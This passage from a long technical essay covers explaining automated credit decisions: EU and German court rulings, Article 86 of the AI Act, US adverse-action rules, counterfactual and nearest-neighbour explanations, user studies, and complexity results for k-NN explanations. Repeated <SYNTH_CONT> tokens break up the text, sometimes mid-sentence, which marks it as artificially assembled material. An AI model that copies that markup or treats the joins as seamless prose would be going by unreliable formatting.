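Proving this may be difficult for a customer who sees neither the score nor the company's rules. In Germany, LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), a regional court judgment, makes it easier. If a company pays for an agency's scores, the court presumes that they decisively influenced its decision unless somebody shows otherwise. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof did not treat companies' purchase of the scores as a substitute for a finding about the individual.

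PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules* describes a related case that the Austrian court decided on the same day. A consumer had asked for the statistics that an agency had used in his score, arguing that they were personal data because the agency had selected them by his age and place of residence. The court held that general statistics do not become personal data just because an agency uses them to calculate someone's score. It left open whether the agency must disclose them as part of the logic behind the score. Under the two rulings, a person who has been scored but not yet refused can see the score but does not yet have the right to learn how it was calculated.

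Courts may ask companies to give refused customers considerable detail. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that in November 2025 an administrative court in Wiesbaden faulted SCHUFA for not explaining the specific factors and weighting behind one consumer's score of 85.96%. A lender had rejected the consumer's loan application. Factors and weights are closer to the Vienna expert's list than to a single counterfactual, so a company that relies only on the suggestion in CK's case is taking a risk.

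### Two neighbouring duties

The GDPR right that CK used covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so it may not apply when a loan officer makes a real decision with a score as one input. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to risk, addresses this gap by covering decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Someone who is significantly affected by such a decision, and who considers the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, can demand an explanation from the organisation that uses the system. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only where EU law does not already provide it.

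The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date. In May 2026 the EU's legislators provisionally agreed to postpone the requirements for high-risk systems of this type to 2 December 2027. The postponed sections include the rules that define which systems are high-risk, but not Article 86. A refused customer could therefore argue that the right already exists, and a lender could reply that it applies to no systems until the definition takes effect.

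American law requires less and has done so for much longer. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. The lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. According to the official commentary on the regulation, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The commentary also allows the lender to leave out how or why a factor counted against the applicant, which many respondents to the Consumer Reports survey wanted to know.

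The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that oversees these rules, explained in a 2022 circular that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if this prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. In a 2023 circular, the bureau added that a lender may not just tick the nearest item on the bureau's sample form when the real reason is something else. In May 2025 the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents. The two circulars appear not to have been among them, but even if they were, lenders would still have to give reasons, because the statute and the regulation require it.

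The American duty and the suggestion in CK's case can produce different letters. A principal reason names a feature that lowered the score, but changing that feature may not reverse the decision, in which case it is useless as a counterfactual. In the worked example, an American letter could accurately give "too much debt" as a secondary reason even though reducing the debt would not reverse the network's decision.

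### Counterfactuals as a way to comply

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had proposed counterfactuals for this purpose in 2017, in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. They wanted an explanation to help people understand a decision, contest it and see what they could change to get a better result next time. Their point was that none of this requires the person to follow the model's internal calculations. To find a counterfactual x′ for an applicant x, the company minimises

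λ ( f(x′) − y′ )² + d(x, x′)

Here y′ is the score that would have led to approval. The first term is large when x′ misses that score and the second is large when x′ is far from the applicant. The company raises λ until the score comes close enough to y′, which leaves the nearest case that would have succeeded. For the distance, the paper adds up the changes in all features after dividing each by how widely that feature varies in the data:

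d(x, x′) = Σⱼ |xⱼ − x′ⱼ| / MADⱼ

MADⱼ is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of feature j from its middle value. Dividing by it keeps the choice of units from affecting the result, and adding absolute differences tends to produce an answer that changes only a few features.

The proposal suits a company that wants to protect its model, since one counterfactual reveals little about the rest of it. An authority can also easily verify part of the explanation, whatever kind of model it is, by entering the changed data and seeing whether the answer changes. In a case like CK's, this would expose an invented explanation if the company lets the authority test the model it actually used.

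The formula obscures the fact that the agency calculated CK's score but the phone operator decided what to do with it. Without the operator's threshold, the agency can tell CK how her score would have changed if her data had been different, but not which change would have got her the contract. The operator knows the threshold but may know nothing about the model. One of them has to get the missing information from the other.

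Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020) raised more general objections in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*. Both kinds of explanation present a few features out of many, and someone has to choose which. Even with two features, the applicant in the worked example had several true counterfactuals under a single model. A distance formula that divides each change by the spread in the data can rank them, but it does not measure how hard a change is for a particular person. An extra 5,000 a year may be one promotion away for one applicant and out of reach for another. To choose well, the lender would have to learn much more about the applicant's life.

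The other objection is that changing a number in a file is different from changing the applicant's circumstances. Someone who takes a better-paid job also resets their years with their employer, which may lower the score again. The new job may also cause problems at home that the lender never sees.

How much these objections matter depends on why the customer wants the explanation. The second is serious if the letter is meant as advice, but less so if the customer wants to contest the decision, which is the purpose the Court of Justice emphasised. For example, learning that a different date of birth would have changed the decision could support CK's challenge, even though she cannot change her date of birth.

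The problem of choice becomes worse when the customer wants to contest the decision. A company can truthfully tell CK that a higher income would have changed the decision and leave out that a different address would have done so too. Wachter and colleagues recommended giving several different counterfactuals, which helps only if the company does not select the convenient ones. A safer rule would be to report for every input whether changing it alone would have reversed the decision. The Vienna expert's neighbouring intervals come close to this. The rule would still miss cases in which two features have to change together, but the company could no longer choose which inputs to omit.

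### What each method could supply

A lender using k-NN can tell an applicant, "We compared you with the five most similar past customers, and four of them did not pay." This is concise, intelligible and exactly what the model did. But the evidence consists of other people's financial records, so the lender may have to show the neighbours to an authority or court, and the applicant may see only a reduced version. The explanation also doesn't name any feature of the applicant, so it doesn't give a principal reason of the kind required in the United States. To provide one, or a counterfactual, the lender has to do further calculations with the stored cases. Finding the smallest change that would reverse the decision can take a lot of computation when the file is large, as the complexity results of 2025 show. The lender also needs to keep a copy of the file as it stood on the day of the decision,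 since each customer added later can change the neighbours. It may need this copy for years, as CK's dispute had lasted more than five years by the time of the ruling.

A linear SVM is the easiest to fit to all these duties. The lender can list the inputs, rank the reasons by how far each feature lowered the score compared with a reference applicant, and calculate the closest counterfactual, measured in straight-line distance, without any search:

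x′ = x − f(x) w / ‖w‖²

Here ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and x′ lies exactly on the boundary. The weights do not show why a feature predicts default.

Most of this convenience disappears with a Gaussian kernel. The lender has to search for counterfactuals numerically. The formula also contains the support vectors, which are records of past customers, so disclosing it would raise the same privacy problem as showing the neighbours.

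A neural network's formula normally contains no list of customers, but a table of its weights is the sort of disclosure that the Court of Justice considered insufficient. The lender can provide the list of inputs and a set of counterfactuals. It can usually find the counterfactuals by following the network's slopes, though a search may stall in a flat region like the one in the worked example. It can use Shapley values to identify the principal reasons, but their ranking depends on the reference applicant. All this would tell the customer a fair amount about one decision, but it would not explain the principles by which the network treats people in general, and a strict court could ask for more.

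None of these rules specifies which types of model are permitted. The GDPR provisions refer to automated processing and profiling, Article 86 refers to systems classed as high-risk by their use, and the American duty applies even when a person assesses the application without a model. A lender may use a neural network if the lender can produce the required explanation.

Some of the rules are still easier to apply to a points table. Regulation B allows a statistically sound scoring system to use age, but not to assign a negative value to the age of an applicant who is 62 or older. If Jane, the 67-year-old retiree, had applied to an American lender with a linear points table, the lender could look up what her age contributed. With a Gaussian SVM or a network, the lender would have to vary the age in many applications and see how the scores changed. k-NN assigns no value to age, but a difference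 in age can still determine which past customers it compares her with.

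## Showing people similar past cases: the Dublin experiments on nearest neighbours

k-NN produces an explanation in the course of deciding. In the worked example, given the distance metric, the votes of D, F and C were the whole basis of X's refusal, so a letter that lists these three people is completely faithful. It is less obvious that X would find the letter convincing, fair or useful. Researchers at Trinity College Dublin ran the early experiments on this. They worked in case-based reasoning, a branch of AI that solves a new problem by retrieving a similar old one and reusing its solution.

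### Drinkers and sick infants

Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey (2003), in *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Case-Based Explanation*, tested a system that predicted blood-alcohol levels from details of a pub visit, such as its length and the number of drinks. In *Evaluating CBR Explanation Capabilities*, a survey of such experiments, Gates and Leake report that 37 participants judged how convincing the predictions were when they came with a similar past case, a rule or no explanation. Participants found predictions with past cases significantly more convincing than those with rules. Pub visits suit this method because most adults know roughly how drink, food and body weight interact and can judge the comparison for themselves.

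Two years later, 12 people tried an extended version, described in *The Best Way to Instil Confidence is by Being Right* (Nugent, Cunningham and Doyle, 2005). This version added an estimate of the system's confidence in its prediction and a text on how the two drinkers differed. When the system's confidence was low, it also showed a second case to balance the first. These notes of caution lowered users' confidence in the system. This is a drawback only if the aim is to win users' confidence, since people ought to trust an uncertain prediction less.

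The group also built a tool for bronchiolitis, a viral infection that affects young children. The tool compared an infant in the emergency department with earlier patients, recommended admission or discharge, and showed one earlier case in support. In *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Explanation in a CBR System*, Doyle and Cunningham (2006) concluded from a clinical test that these explanations made the tool more useful to practitioners.

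Gates and Leake's survey reports that 106 domain experts judged the system and 14 compared the nearest case with one selected to explain. The 106 is probably a count of patients or ratings. Walsh, Doyle and colleagues (2008), in *Comparison of the Evaluations of a Case-Based Reasoning Decision Support Tool*, describe what appears to be the same trial, in which 12 clinicians and two specialists rated the tool's output for 109 patients. They measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement on the recommended action was moderate, between 0.49 and 0.56. The treating clinicians and one specialist reached 0.36 on whether the past case was useful, while the other specialist's agreement with anyone on this question was no better than chance. A designer who asks one or two experts which cases will help may therefore learn little about what other users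 think.

The system had not made a decision about any of these participants. The blood-alcohol studies also measured how convincing or reassuring an explanation was, and a convincing explanation of a wrong decision harms the person it concerns. Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and Cremers (2021) compared explanations that used examples with explanations that used rules. According to the results quoted by Dodge (2022) in *Position*, both seemed to persuade people to follow advice even when it was incorrect, and neither improved their performance compared with no explanation.

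### Which case to show

X could easily dismiss both defaulters in the bank's letter by saying that they defaulted because they were worse off. D had the same income as X but owed 10,000 more, and F owed as much as X but had no income.

Bridge and Cummins (2005), in *Knowledge Lite Explanation Oriented Retrieval*, illustrate the problem with the example of a friend who tells you that you are too drunk to drive. She proves little by mentioning somebody of your size who drank more than you and was over the limit. It is harder to dismiss an example of somebody your size who drank less than you and was still over the limit. Lawyers call this an a fortiori argument. Geometrically, the second drinker lies between you and the decision boundary. For X, the equivalent would be a defaulter with a higher income and a smaller debt. The bank's file has none, because E earned more than X but owed twice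 as much.

Doyle, Cunningham and colleagues proposed in *Explanation oriented retrieval* that systems should look for such cases instead of simply showing the nearest neighbour. Bridge and Cummins report that, in their test, an expert preferred the case nearer the boundary in eight out of nine comparisons. In the ninth, the nearest neighbour was identical to the person in question. A practical drawback of the method is that an expert has to draw a curve for each combination of feature and outcome, showing how useful a difference in that feature is to the argument. A credit file with 23 features and two outcomes would need 46 curves.

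Bridge and Cummins replaced the curves with the distances that k-NN already uses. In the simplest version, the system finds the closest past case with a different outcome from the person's. Then, among the cases with the same outcome as the person's, it shows the one most similar to that case. They tried it on the details and breathalyser readings of 127 drinkers, collected in Dublin pubs one evening in February 2005. Of 30 staff and students, 27 found its choice more convincing than the one made with the curves, and two preferred the one made with the curves. The experiment left out plain nearest neighbours, so it compares only ways of finding a borderline case. It also used only correct predictions, so it cannot show whether such a case would make a wrong prediction equally convincing.

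The evidence that borderline cases beat nearest ones is also mixed. Gates, Leake and Wilkerson report in *Cases are King* that participants in the Dublin group's 2006 evaluation favoured the borderline cases for bronchiolitis but not for the other two subjects, blood alcohol and an e-clinic. The Dublin researchers suggested that bronchiolitis is more complex, so it is harder to see which way each difference points. A sample printout supports this. The tool recommended admitting an infant and cited an earlier patient who was older, had responded better to treatment and had still been admitted. Those differences make a good a fortiori argument for admitting the infant. However, the earlier patient had also struggled more visibly for breath before treatment, which weakens the comparison, and a reader without medical training would probably miss this.

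A bank that selects a case because it is persuasive also loses the main advantage of k-NN. The case may not be among the k neighbours that voted, and the letter would then present somebody who played no part in the decision. A borderline defaulter may also be unusual, and the bank would be showing that person because the comparison is hard to dispute. If the bank uses such a case, it should also list the actual neighbours, including any who repaid.

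People do not always welcome evidence on both sides. Gates, Leake and Wilkerson had 89 people each judge 12 blood-alcohol predictions, about half of them wrong. The explanation was the nearest case alone, the nearest case with a table or a text comparing it with the drinker, or the nearest cases from both sides of the limit. Adding the opposing case lowered ratings, which were between 0.3 and 0.4 of a point lower than with the table on five-point scales for information quality, convincingness and trust. Most participants had a scientific or technical background, and all were judging predictions about strangers.

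A refused applicant might react differently. In the 2006 evaluation, opposing cases had little effect overall but helped participants who thought the recommendation was wrong, and many refused applicants will think that about their refusal. Ahn and Alikhani's readers also preferred to compare a refused applicant with somebody who had got the loan. X's three neighbours include C, who got the loan.

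### Sarah, Claire and the price of car insurance

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, asked about justice instead of how convincing the explanations were. In one of their scenarios, an insurer's computer denies Sarah the cheapest premium. She is 35, has driven for 17 years, covers 800 miles a month and does 20% of her driving at night. The insurer tells her that the decision rests on thousands of past cases and describes one, that of Claire, who was 38, had 18 years' experience, drove 850 miles a month and made 25% of her trips at night. Claire had one accident in the following year.

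The other explanation styles were feature attributions, counterfactuals, and outcome statistics for people of the same age, sex or other characteristics. The researchers first interviewed 19 people in a laboratory. Several objected to judging one person by another's record. One, discussing a refused promotion, said the earlier employee used for comparison might have done badly for other reasons. Another thought a lender should consider "ability to pay back the loan", not the characteristics of people who had failed to repay.

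In the two online experiments that followed, the case-based style did badly mainly in one. In the first experiment, 325 people each saw 12 decisions, with either the same style of explanation throughout or no explanation. Style generally made no significant difference to how just they thought the decisions were. The exceptions were their ratings of the fairness of the process in loan decisions (p = 0.046) and of whether the factors were appropriate (p = 0.001).

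In the second experiment, 65 people considered applicants who had been turned down by four lenders or four insurers, each of which explained its decisions in a different style. This time, the style affected how participants judged the process and the factors in both settings, and whether they thought the applicant deserved the outcome in the loan setting. Explanations that used a similar case scored consistently lower than counterfactual ones on these judgements, and occasionally lower than the other styles.

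Someone who receives a single letter is in a position closer to that of the first group. On this evidence, that person would not necessarily find a lender less just if it explained its decision with neighbours rather than a counterfactual. The difference would matter to people who apply to several lenders and to a regulator comparing formats.

The Dublin results and those of Binns and colleagues can both be true, because the Dublin researchers compared cases with rules, whereas Binns and colleagues compared them with counterfactuals. The subject matters too. Alcohol affects similar bodies in similar ways, so another drinker's reading is evidence about yours, but Claire's accident may have been bad luck. Claire is also a weak choice by the Dublin group's standard. She drove more than Sarah, and more of it at night, so Sarah can dismiss the comparison, as X can with D and F. Binns and colleagues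 wrote the explanations themselves, and a better-chosen case might have scored higher.

Dodge reports a similar result from a 2019 experiment that used a real model and real data on reoffending. Participants again judged the case-based style the least fair. One objected that the system had compared a defendant with "only 22 other identical individuals", of whom little more than half had reoffended. In 16% of the test cases, most of the identical people had the opposite outcome from the one predicted, so the explanation contradicted the decision. The model was not k-NN, which avoids this contradiction because its decision always matches the majority of the neighbours. But k-NN typically uses far fewer than 22 neighbours, so the complaint about small numbers applies even more to k-NN.

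### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly put participants in the lender's or valuer's position. In *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) had 288 people accept or reject eight loan requests with no AI, with an AI's prediction alone, or with a prediction and one of four styles of explanation. Counterfactuals improved accuracy overall, although participants found them harder to understand. Their main findings do not include a similar benefit from examples. Cau and Spano also report that, in their earlier study of stock trading, people followed the AI when it was confident but wrong more often after seeing examples than after seeing attributions or rules.

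Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Comparables XAI*, argue that examples fail when they differ from the new case in many ways at once and the reader has to guess how much each difference should change the estimate. They borrow a method from estate agents, who adjust the sale price of a similar house to account for its differences from yours. Suppose a house sold for 500,000 dollars and is 500 square feet smaller than yours but three miles closer to the centre. If 1,000 square feet add 20,000 dollars and each mile from the centre takes off 5,000, the adjusted price is 500,000 + 10,000 − 15,000 = 495,000 dollars. Fixed rates can mislead, so they change the example into the new case one feature at a time and show how the model's estimate changes at each step. In their user studies, this method gave people the most accurate estimates and the narrowest ranges of uncertainty, ahead of unadjusted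 examples and examples adjusted at fixed rates.

The same idea works for X's refusal. It starts from C, who had an income of 2 and a debt of 1 and whom 3-NN would approve. If C's debt rises to X's level, two of the three nearest neighbours are still people who repaid. If the income then falls to X's level, the vote changes to refusal. In the reverse order, the vote changes as soon as the income falls, so the income is again the reason for the refusal. X learns more from this than from the bare list of neighbours, but the bank has to calculate it separately. Nobody seems to have tested it yet on people whom a lender has refused.

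### Why these cases count as similar

A list of neighbours does not show which metric selected them. If the bank had counted squared differences in debt five times as heavily as squared differences in income, X's neighbours would have been F, B and D instead of D, F and C. X would still have been refused, but would have seen different people without knowing why.

Nugent and Cunningham (2005), in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, point out that a metric can contain much expert knowledge, and that a novice who lacks it may not see why a case is relevant. A novice may also assume that every shared feature supports the decision, when some count against it. One remedy is to say which features support the decision and which count against it. Another is to show the comparison in a table, as Gates, Leake and Wilkerson did. Their tables did not score significantly higher than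 the nearest case alone, perhaps because people can compare drinkers without help, though credit files may be harder to compare.

Nugent and Cunningham propose learning the weights. Their system makes many slightly altered copies of the new case, gets the model's prediction for each, and fits a weighted sum of the features to the results. Features with larger weights then count for more in the search for similar cases. They designed this for neural networks and other opaque models, where it can find cases closer to what the model treats as similar. If a bank used k-NN, it would have to use the learned weights in the vote too, or the people in the letter might not be the ones whose cases determined the decision. It would also have to explain the weights, which brings back part of the problem that showing neighbours was supposed to avoid.

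### Distance with many features

"Nearest" also means less as the number of features grows. Suppose that n features are unrelated and each is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For two random applicants, the squared difference in one feature averages 1/6, with a standard deviation of about 0.197. Adding up n of them gives

standard deviation of d² / average of d² = 0.197√n / (n/6) ≈ 1.18/√n

With two features, the typical variation in squared distance is 84% of the average, so some applicants are much closer than others. With 23 features it is 25%, and with 1,000 it is under 4%, where the nearest neighbour is hardly more similar to the applicant than someone chosen at random. Features in real files overlap, so a file of 23 features behaves as if it had fewer. Irrelevant features are the most harmful, because they change who is nearest without helping to predict repayment.

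The usual replies are to drop irrelevant features or to learn a metric from past outcomes that gives them little or no weight. Either can restore useful neighbours if only a few features matter. But Dodge points out that the file may omit something important, and neither method fixes that. Two applicants can be neighbours on paper only because the bank never recorded what separates them. Dodge also notes that the same distance can mean different things in different places. Near the boundary, a small difference between two people can reverse the decision, while far from it a much larger one changes nothing. X cannot tell from a list of neighbours alone which situation applies.

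### Other people's records

Removing names from the neighbours' records may not be enough to protect their privacy. Dodge warns that a combination such as sex, birth date and location can identify somebody indirectly. Sarah might recognise Claire from her age, mileage and accident if they lived in the same village. A lender can give less exact details, such as an age band instead of an age, but then the applicant can't check the comparison precisely.

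Another option is to use prototypes, which are typical cases that each stand for a group. In the worked example, averaging the three defaulters gives a prototype at (1, 3), and averaging the three who repaid gives one at about (3, 1.33). The bank could then give each applicant the label of the closer prototype. This rule classifies all six past applicants correctly and refuses X, whose squared distances from the two prototypes are 1 and 4.4. The explanation is short, and it is faithful because the bank does decide by comparing X with two typical customers. But the average defaulter has the same income and debt as D, so even an average can reproduce a real person's record. This is less likely in a large file, but two averages may then be too crude to predict well.

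A lender could also generate synthetic cases, which are invented records with the same general patterns as the real ones. If it still uses the real records to make decisions but shows applicants synthetic neighbours, the explanation is no longer faithful. To keep it faithful, the lender would have to run k-NN on the synthetic records. It would also have to check that the predictions are still accurate and that no synthetic record is a near copy of a real one. Applicants would have to know that the cases are invented, which may make them less persuasive, since Nugent and Cunningham thought the great strength of case-based explanation was that the cases really happened.

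## Finding the features behind a nearest-neighbour decision: the complexity results of 2025

Applicants who are given a list of neighbours still don't know which of their own features decided the outcome. Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, a revised version of a paper published in 2025, worked out how much computation it takes to identify those features. Their first example is a 1-NN classifier that separates handwritten 4s from 9s, using images of 784 black or white pixels. It labels one image a 4 because the most similar stored image is a 4. If 13 particular pixels change colour, the most similar stored image is a 9, so the label changes to 9. Changing fewer than 13 pixels never changes this image's label.

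Barceló and colleagues argue that showing neighbours is impractical when each has hundreds or thousands of features and nobody knows which matter. Anyone can compare two pictures of a digit at a glance, but someone comparing two records with 784 entries each would find many differences, most of them irrelevant to the decision. Naming the 13 entries that matter is far more useful, provided that each means something to the reader.

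Trial and error will not find the pixels, because there are about 6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose 13 out of 784. Computational complexity theory can help determine whether a faster method exists, because it classifies problems by how quickly the work needed to solve them grows with the size of the input.

A problem is in P if some algorithm solves it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP, the class of yes/no problems whose "yes" answers are quick to verify. A yes/no problem is in coNP if its "no" answers are quick to verify. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is as hard as anything in it.

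A refused applicant might ask, "Would changing at most two features get me the loan?" This is an NP question, because one successful change proves the answer is yes. Whether certain features guarantee the refusal is a coNP question, because one approved applicant with the same values for those features proves the answer is no.

NP-hard problems have no fast general algorithm unless P equals NP, which few experts believe but nobody has ruled out. Aaronson (2026) reported in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a proof of a related algebraic conjecture on 23 November 2026. He still called P ≠ NP a conjecture.

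### A sufficient reason by hand

Barceló and colleagues illustrate sufficient reasons with three yes/no features and a dataset of all eight possible cases. The cases (0,1,1), (1,0,1) and (1,1,1) are positive and the other five are negative. Suppose the features are a job, savings and a guarantor, in that order, and that positive means the customer repaid. A new applicant with none of the three, (0,0,0), is refused under 1-NN because the identical past customer defaulted.

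All four past customers without a guarantor defaulted, so an applicant without one is refused whatever the other two features are. In the paper's notation, {3} is a sufficient reason. So is {1,2}, because both past customers with neither a job nor savings defaulted. Having no job is not enough alone, since customer (0,1,1) repaid, and neither is having no savings, since customer (1,0,1) repaid. Both {3} and {1,2} are minimal, meaning that removing any feature would make them insufficient, but {3} is the smallest.

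A simple procedure finds a minimal reason by starting with all the features and trying to drop them one at a time. It drops a feature only if the rest still guarantee the refusal. The bank ends up with {1,2} if it tries to drop the guarantor first, and with {3} if it tries to drop the job first. The reason the applicant reads can therefore depend on the order in which a programmer happened to list the features.

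Both reasons are true, but acting on only one of them may not change the decision. An applicant who hears only about the job and the savings could acquire both and still be refused for lack of a guarantor. A counterfactual has to change at least one feature in every sufficient reason, so here the applicant would need a guarantor and either a job or savings.

### Results for three distances

The computation needed to find these explanations depends on the distance metric. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance used so far. City-block distance adds up the absolute differences in all features, and Hamming distance counts how many yes/no features differ. The table gives the results of Barceló and colleagues for odd k fixed in advance.

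| Distance | k | Nearest counterfactual | Checking a sufficient reason | Smallest sufficient reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | any | P | P | NP-complete |
| City-block | 1 | NP-complete | P | NP-complete |
| City-block | 3 or more | NP-complete | coNP-complete | NP-hard, exact class unknown |
| Hamming | 1 | NP-complete | P | NP-complete |
| Hamming | 3 or more | NP-complete | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

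Σ₂ᵖ is a class above NP. Its hardest problems would probably stay hard even for a computer that could answer any NP question instantly.

The smallest sufficient reason is hard to find under every distance. It must rule out every route to approval, and each feature in it blocks some routes. Choosing the fewest features that together block every route is a version of a covering problem known to be NP-hard. A minimal reason takes much less computation to find wherever checking is in P, because the procedure above needs only one check per feature.

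### Why Euclidean distance makes counterfactuals easier

An applicant x is at least as close to past customer a as to past customer c when

(a − c) · x ≥ ½ (a − c) · (a + c)

Comparing the two squared distances cancels the squares of x, so the condition is linear and its boundary is flat. To find a counterfactual, the bank can list every group of past customers who could win the vote, write down the conditions under which they win, and find the nearest point that meets them. This last step is a convex problem, which standard algorithms solve quickly.

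In the loan example, X had an income of 1 and a debt of 2 and was refused a loan under 3-NN. Approval needs two customers who repaid, with at most one defaulter closer than either of them. Suppose the two who repaid are B(3,2) and C(2,1), and D is the defaulter allowed to be closer. B and C must then both be at least as close as the other defaulters, E and F. For B and F, a − c is (3,0), so the condition is 3 × income ≥ 4.5, or an income of at least 1.5. The other three conditions already hold at an income of 1.5 and a debt of 2, so the nearest point in this region is 0.5 away from X. There are nine such regions, one for each choice of two customers who repaid and one permitted defaulter, and none of the others is closer to X.

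The number of regions soon becomes unmanageable as k grows. With 500 customers who repaid and 500 who defaulted, there are 500 regions for k = 1, about 62 million for k = 3 and about 2.6 trillion for k = 5. For any fixed k, the number of regions grows as a power of the file size, so the problem is in P, but the exponent rises with k.

A better algorithm probably can't avoid this growth. Barceló and colleagues show this by linking the search for the nearest counterfactual to the clique problem, which asks whether a network contains k people who all know one another. They represent each person as a past customer, with all customers equally far from the applicant and those who know each other slightly closer together. To win k votes at once, the applicant has to move towards k of these customers, and the move is shortest when all k know one another. A method that found the nearest counterfactual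 quickly for large k would therefore also find cliques quickly, which most complexity theorists believe is impossible.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption of the same kind, holds that a standard logic problem takes exponential time in the worst case. Science Official's *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its models have disproved the hypothesis, and that independent researchers are examining the claim. If the disproof holds, the belief about cliques will lose one supporting argument but could still be true.

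### Why the other two distances make them hard

Under city-block distance, finding the nearest counterfactual is NP-complete even for 1-NN with one customer who repaid and one who defaulted. Suppose that on some feature the applicant is at 0, the defaulter at 2.8 and the customer who repaid at 3. Raising the feature from 0 to 2.8 doesn't help, because it brings the applicant closer to both customers by the same amount. Only the last 0.2 helps, because it brings the applicant closer to the customer who repaid and further from the defaulter. Each feature therefore has a required change and a benefit, and the bank has to find the set of features with the smallest total change that gives enough total benefit. This is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard when there are many features. Under Euclidean distance, by contrast, the difference between the two squared distances changes at a constant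 rate as soon as the feature starts to move.

A yes/no feature, such as whether an applicant is employed, can't be partly changed. With only one stored case on each side, the problem is still easy under Hamming distance, because every useful change counts as one change and helps equally. It becomes hard when there are many stored cases, because a change that takes the applicant away from one defaulter may bring them closer to another. Switching to Euclidean distance doesn't help a bank that uses yes/no features, because it ranks the neighbours in the same order as Hamming distance does.

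Checking a sufficient reason stays easy for 1-NN because it takes only a few test cases. To test whether lacking a guarantor is enough for refusal, the bank takes each customer who repaid and removes the guarantor, leaving everything else unchanged. This gives (0,1,0), (1,0,0) and (1,1,0). 1-NN refuses all three, and Barceló and colleagues prove that it must then refuse everyone without a guarantor. This shortcut fails for k = 3, because approval requires being close to two customers who repaid, and the applicant who best balances closeness to both may not resemble either of them.

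### What a laptop could solve

Hard problems can still be manageable at moderate sizes. Barceló and colleagues tested this for k = 1 on a 2020 MacBook Pro, using handwritten digits and random yes/no data. For counterfactuals under Hamming distance, they compared an integer programming solver, which optimises a formula over whole numbers, with a SAT solver, which searches for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. The integer programming solver handled larger problems, but it used eight processor threads and the SAT solver used only one. They also timed counterfactuals under Euclidean distance and minimal sufficient reasons under city-block distance.

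The researchers concluded that computing explanations is practical for hundreds of features and up to a thousand stored cases. Their introduction gives a higher figure, thousands of cases in under two minutes. A large lender's file would be far bigger, and the SAT method needs one condition for every pair of a positive and a negative case, so doubling the file quadruples the number of conditions. The experiments did not cover finding the smallest sufficient reason or any k above 1.

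### Comparison with linear models, trees and networks

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) had already asked the same questions about other models with yes/no features. They proposed calling one class of models more interpretable than another, for a given question, if the question falls in a lower complexity class for the first than for the second. Their results combine with those for Hamming distance as follows.

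| Model, yes/no features | Nearest counterfactual | Checking a sufficient reason | Smallest sufficient reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | P | P | P |
| Decision tree | P | P | NP-complete |
| 1-NN | NP-complete | P | NP-complete |
| k-NN, k at least 3 | NP-complete | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Multilayer network | NP-complete | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

A linear SVM decides the same way as the linear models in the first row, so those results apply to it. The bank ranks the features by how strongly each one supports the refusal and reverses them, strongest first, until the decision changes. The same ranking gives the smallest sufficient reason.

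On these three questions, k-NN with three or more neighbours is in the same complexity classes as a multilayer network and ranks well below a linear SVM, although the conventional ranking places it above both. This comparison leaves out the neighbours themselves, which k-NN supplies as an explanation without extra computation. k-NN also does better with numerical features and Euclidean distance, as the earlier table shows. Two problems in the same class can also take very different amounts of time on a real file.

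The result also depends on the choice of questions. Another question in the 2020 paper is how many of the possible applicants with certain values the model would accept. An algorithm can compute this number quickly for a decision tree, but for linear models the problem is as hard as for networks. An algorithm can quickly approximate the number for a linear model but, under standard assumptions, not for a network. Barceló and colleagues also found evidence that depth matters, since under a further assumption the nearest counterfactual is harder to find for networks with 36 layers than for those with six. They do not claim that complexity is the right definition of interpretability, which most researchers define by what people understand.

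### Later results on networks and kernel SVMs

Even a rough answer can be hard to find. In *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) studied the formula by Wachter and colleagues, which scores a change by adding its size to a penalty for missing the desired output. They proved that, unless P equals NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a score within even an exponentially large factor of the best one. This holds for k-NN and for networks with a single hidden layer, when the features are yes/no and the model predicts a number.

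The proof uses models built to produce the desired output only if the inputs solve a logic puzzle, and to give an enormous error for every other input. An ordinary lender using 1-NN, however, can normally produce an approved application by copying the record of a customer who repaid, though the change may be much larger than necessary.

Some network designs make decisions easier to explain. An additive network has a separate small network for each feature and adds up their outputs. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) reports that finding the smallest sufficient reason for such a network takes a number of solver queries proportional to the number of features. If each small network can combine a few features, the problem becomes as hard as it is for a general network. Each query is an NP-complete problem, so explaining even a purely additive network can be slow.

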